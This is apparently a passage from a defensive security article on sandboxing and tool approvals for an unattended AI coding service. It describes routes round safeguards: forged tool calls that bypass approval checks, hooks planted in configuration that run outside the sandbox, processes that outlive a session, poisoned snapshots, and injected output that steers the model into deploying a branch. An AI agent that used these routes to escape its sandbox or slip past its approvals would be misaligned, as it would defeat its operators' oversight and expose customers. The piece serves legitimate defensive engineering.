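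Host-executed tools have their own setting, `toolApproval`, and also run automatically unless the developer changes it. If a developer adds `deployPreview` and keeps the defaults, the agent can run any shell command and publish a branch without approval. The permissive default is defensible for commands in a disposable sandbox but harder to defend for tools that use the host's credentials.

If the developer sets a tool to `user-approval`, a call to it pauses the turn until somebody answers. If the setting is `denied`, the model gets a refusal and the host never runs the function. For the SDK's ordinary agents, AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* also describes rules that depend on the input, such as requiring a person's approval only for payments above 1,000. The HarnessAgent documentation describes a map with a status for each tool, so the service would do better to put any rule about particular branches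 inside `deployPreview`.

### Whether approval would have stopped a forged request

If `deployPreview` had required approval, the forged request might still have run on an unpatched adapter. HarnessAgent handles these approvals on the host, where the install hook couldn't change the setting. If the host checked for approval before running each tool, the forged request would have waited for a person. But if it checked only when it received the model's tool call, a forged request without such a call might have skipped the check.

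The published material doesn't show which of these happened. NVD describes requests that reached host tools without a matching event from the model, but doesn't mention approvals. The SDK's documentation describes where approvals take place, but not how the vulnerable versions connected them to relay requests. An operator who still runs an old version should therefore upgrade instead of relying on `toolApproval`.

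Even if the check did apply, a person would have had to notice that something was wrong. A request to deploy the customer's branch during an installation is odd, but a busy reviewer might approve it.

### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) lists three controls that the company's AI Red Team considers mandatory and six that it recommends.

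| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to approved destinations | Required | Attackers could otherwise send data out or open a remote shell |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Required | Programs outside the sandbox may later run or trust the changed files |
| Block writes to agent configuration, wherever it is | Required | Hooks and local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox |
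| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Hostile code learns less about the host |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts, under separate accounts where possible | Recommended | This also restricts hooks, skills and MCP startup scripts |
| Use virtualization to separate the kernels | Recommended | A kernel exploit is less likely to reach the host |
| Ask every time an action would break isolation | Recommended | One approval shouldn't cover later actions |
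| Inject secrets instead of sharing them with the agent | Recommended | The agent's environment holds less to steal |
| Manage the sandbox's lifetime | Recommended | Code and secrets otherwise accumulate |

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce the restrictions, because a harness can inspect a command before it starts but can't monitor what the command's subprocesses do. This is consistent with the weak path restrictions Zhu and colleagues measured in several harnesses.

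The guidance is strictest about configuration files, which the agent shouldn't change even with a user's approval. The user has to edit them by hand. For other actions, NVIDIA suggests a company denylist that nobody can override, free access within the workspace, a few specific exceptions, and a prompt for everything else. Nobody is there to answer the prompt in the test-repair service, so the service has to refuse those actions instead. Some legitimate repairs will fail as a result, such as those that need a change to an agent's settings.

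NVIDIA's ranking reflects its main concern, prompt injection on a developer's own computer. A service that runs strangers' code by design should treat virtualization and secret injection as mandatory too. Even on a disposable machine, blocking writes outside the workspace could protect the bridge's own files, which the one-time grant depends on.

None of the nine controls checks which process requested a tool. A team could adopt all of them and still have a relay that accepts forged calls, unless the account separation happened to prevent commands from reaching the relay.

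### Sandboxing each command or the whole harness

Anthropic says Claude Code's command sandbox is not enough on its own for fully unattended runs, because it does not cover file tools, hooks or MCP servers. A sandbox around the whole harness covers them, but the harness then shares that sandbox with the untrusted code.

In the test-repair service, the install hook still shares the sandbox with the runtime and its conversation history, the bridge with its token and relay, the model key or its placeholder, and the settings the runtime will load when it next starts. If everything runs under one account, the hook may be able to read or change most of this.

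The service would be safer with both layers, and Codex's own command sandbox could provide the inner one. The adapter passes Codex's configuration through, but the adapter's managed values override any that conflict, so the operator should test whether commands run in that sandbox.

To wrap the whole harness in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a user has to allow writes to the project, Claude Code's configuration and a temporary directory, and list the network domains the session needs. If the settings file is missing, the runtime still starts with its restrictive defaults, so a successful start doesn't show that it has loaded the user's rules.

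On Linux, the runtime also fixes its list of sensitive paths to protect at launch, so it doesn't protect the Git hooks in any repository the agent clones later. On macOS, the runtime checks each write as it happens, so it protects those hooks too. On both systems, Claude Code needs to write to its own configuration folder, and a hostile session could leave a hook there that runs outside the sandbox at the next launch. Anthropic tells users to deny writes to the paths from which Claude Code loads configuration, and to review whatever stayed writable after an unattended run. If the operator destroys the machine after each job, Claude Code won't launch there again with the altered configuration.

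### Sessions and snapshots that carry files forward

In the AI SDK, if the application created the sandbox itself, `session.destroy()` stops the agent runtime but leaves the sandbox running, so the application also has to call `sandboxSession.destroy()`. Without the second call, the install hook's background process could keep running after the customer has received the repair.

The Codex adapter's `hostDisconnectTimeoutMs` setting can abort a turn if the host disconnects and doesn't reconnect in time. It doesn't apply to suspended turns, and the documentation doesn't describe it as stopping background processes. The service therefore still needs its own job to find and delete abandoned sandboxes.

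Resuming a sandbox carries a different risk, because Vercel can restore a stopped sandbox from a snapshot that includes the files changed in the previous session. If the customer's code could write to the bridge's files, it could prepare a forged call for a later session. Stopping the hook's processes wouldn't prevent this, because the altered bridge would start with the new session.

Templates, the prepared snapshots from which new sandboxes can start, are safer because the service creates them before any customer's code runs. The SDK reuses the saved snapshot until the template's identity changes, which the developer partly controls through a value called `bootstrapHash`. If the identity stays the same, new jobs could start with the same vulnerable package for months. The service should pin the versions it installs, rebuild the template regularly and never make one from a sandbox that has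 run a customer's code.

Fresh sandboxes make follow-up work slower. The service has to install the dependencies again, and a new harness session doesn't replay the old conversation, so the application would have to summarize the earlier repair in its prompt. Some operators may prefer to resume a sandbox for the same customer and repository, which is reasonable if the job has no sensitive tools or keys. Different customers should never share a resumed sandbox.

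### Approval fatigue

Approvals take up people's attention, even though they look easy to add. Anthropic measured an 84% reduction in permission prompts with sandboxing, which would take a developer from 50 prompts a day to about eight. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

People also write rules to avoid being asked to approve commands. OpenAI found in its internal Codex traffic that "a sizable minority of users" allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. Such a rule allows almost anything, because Python can run any script the agent writes. OpenAI also found that fatigue or lack of expertise led some users to approve commands without understanding the consequences.

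OpenAI's response is Auto-review, which lets Codex do more at the sandbox boundary without a person while still blocking many actions that could cause serious harm. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces the user as the reviewer of actions. Anthropic describes the classifier as a control on individual actions and still recommends isolation for unattended runs. That recommendation seems right, because a classifier can misjudge a command, and it reviews the command that starts a test suite rather than everything the tests will do.

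The test-repair service runs unattended, so it would have to add an approval step. The best place for it is the customer's review of the finished branch, because the customer would read the changes anyway. One decision about a specific set of changes is also easier to make well than twenty decisions about shell commands.

### An order for a small team

A small team can't do all of this at once. The order below starts with easy changes that remove whole routes, followed by those that need more engineering.

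1. **Upgrade the adapter and remove host tools.** This deals with forged calls even if the relay has another flaw.
2. **Use a new microVM for each job and destroy it afterwards.** It should share no folders with the host.
3. **Replace standing credentials with limited ones.** Each job gets a model key with a spending limit, and the team checks that the bridge receives a placeholder instead of the real key.
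4. **Restrict outgoing connections.** Most jobs need only a package registry, a code host and the model provider.
5. **Take only a checked patch out of the sandbox.** The service rejects unexpected changes to settings or CI files, and builds the preview in another fresh sandbox.
6. **Separate the customer's commands from the runtime.** Separate accounts and network namespaces protect the bridge and any control server beside it. This comes last because it is the hardest step to combine with dependency installation, and by then there is less in the sandbox worth attacking.

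A team that keeps `deployPreview` available to the model should add the checks inside that function as part of the first step. Hostile output could still persuade the model to call `deployPreview`, and the patched relay would allow the call because the tool is active, the grant matches and the host has supplied the correct branch. NVIDIA's guidance excludes the risk of manipulated model output and leaves it to users.

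The harm then depends on what the service allows a valid call to do. With a narrow tool, the attacker gets one temporary page on a separate domain, built from a branch the job was already working on. If the same tool could deploy to production, the attacker's code could reach the customer's users. A reviewer who read the changes before approving the deployment might stop it, though the model's explanation of the changes could repeat the attacker's claim.
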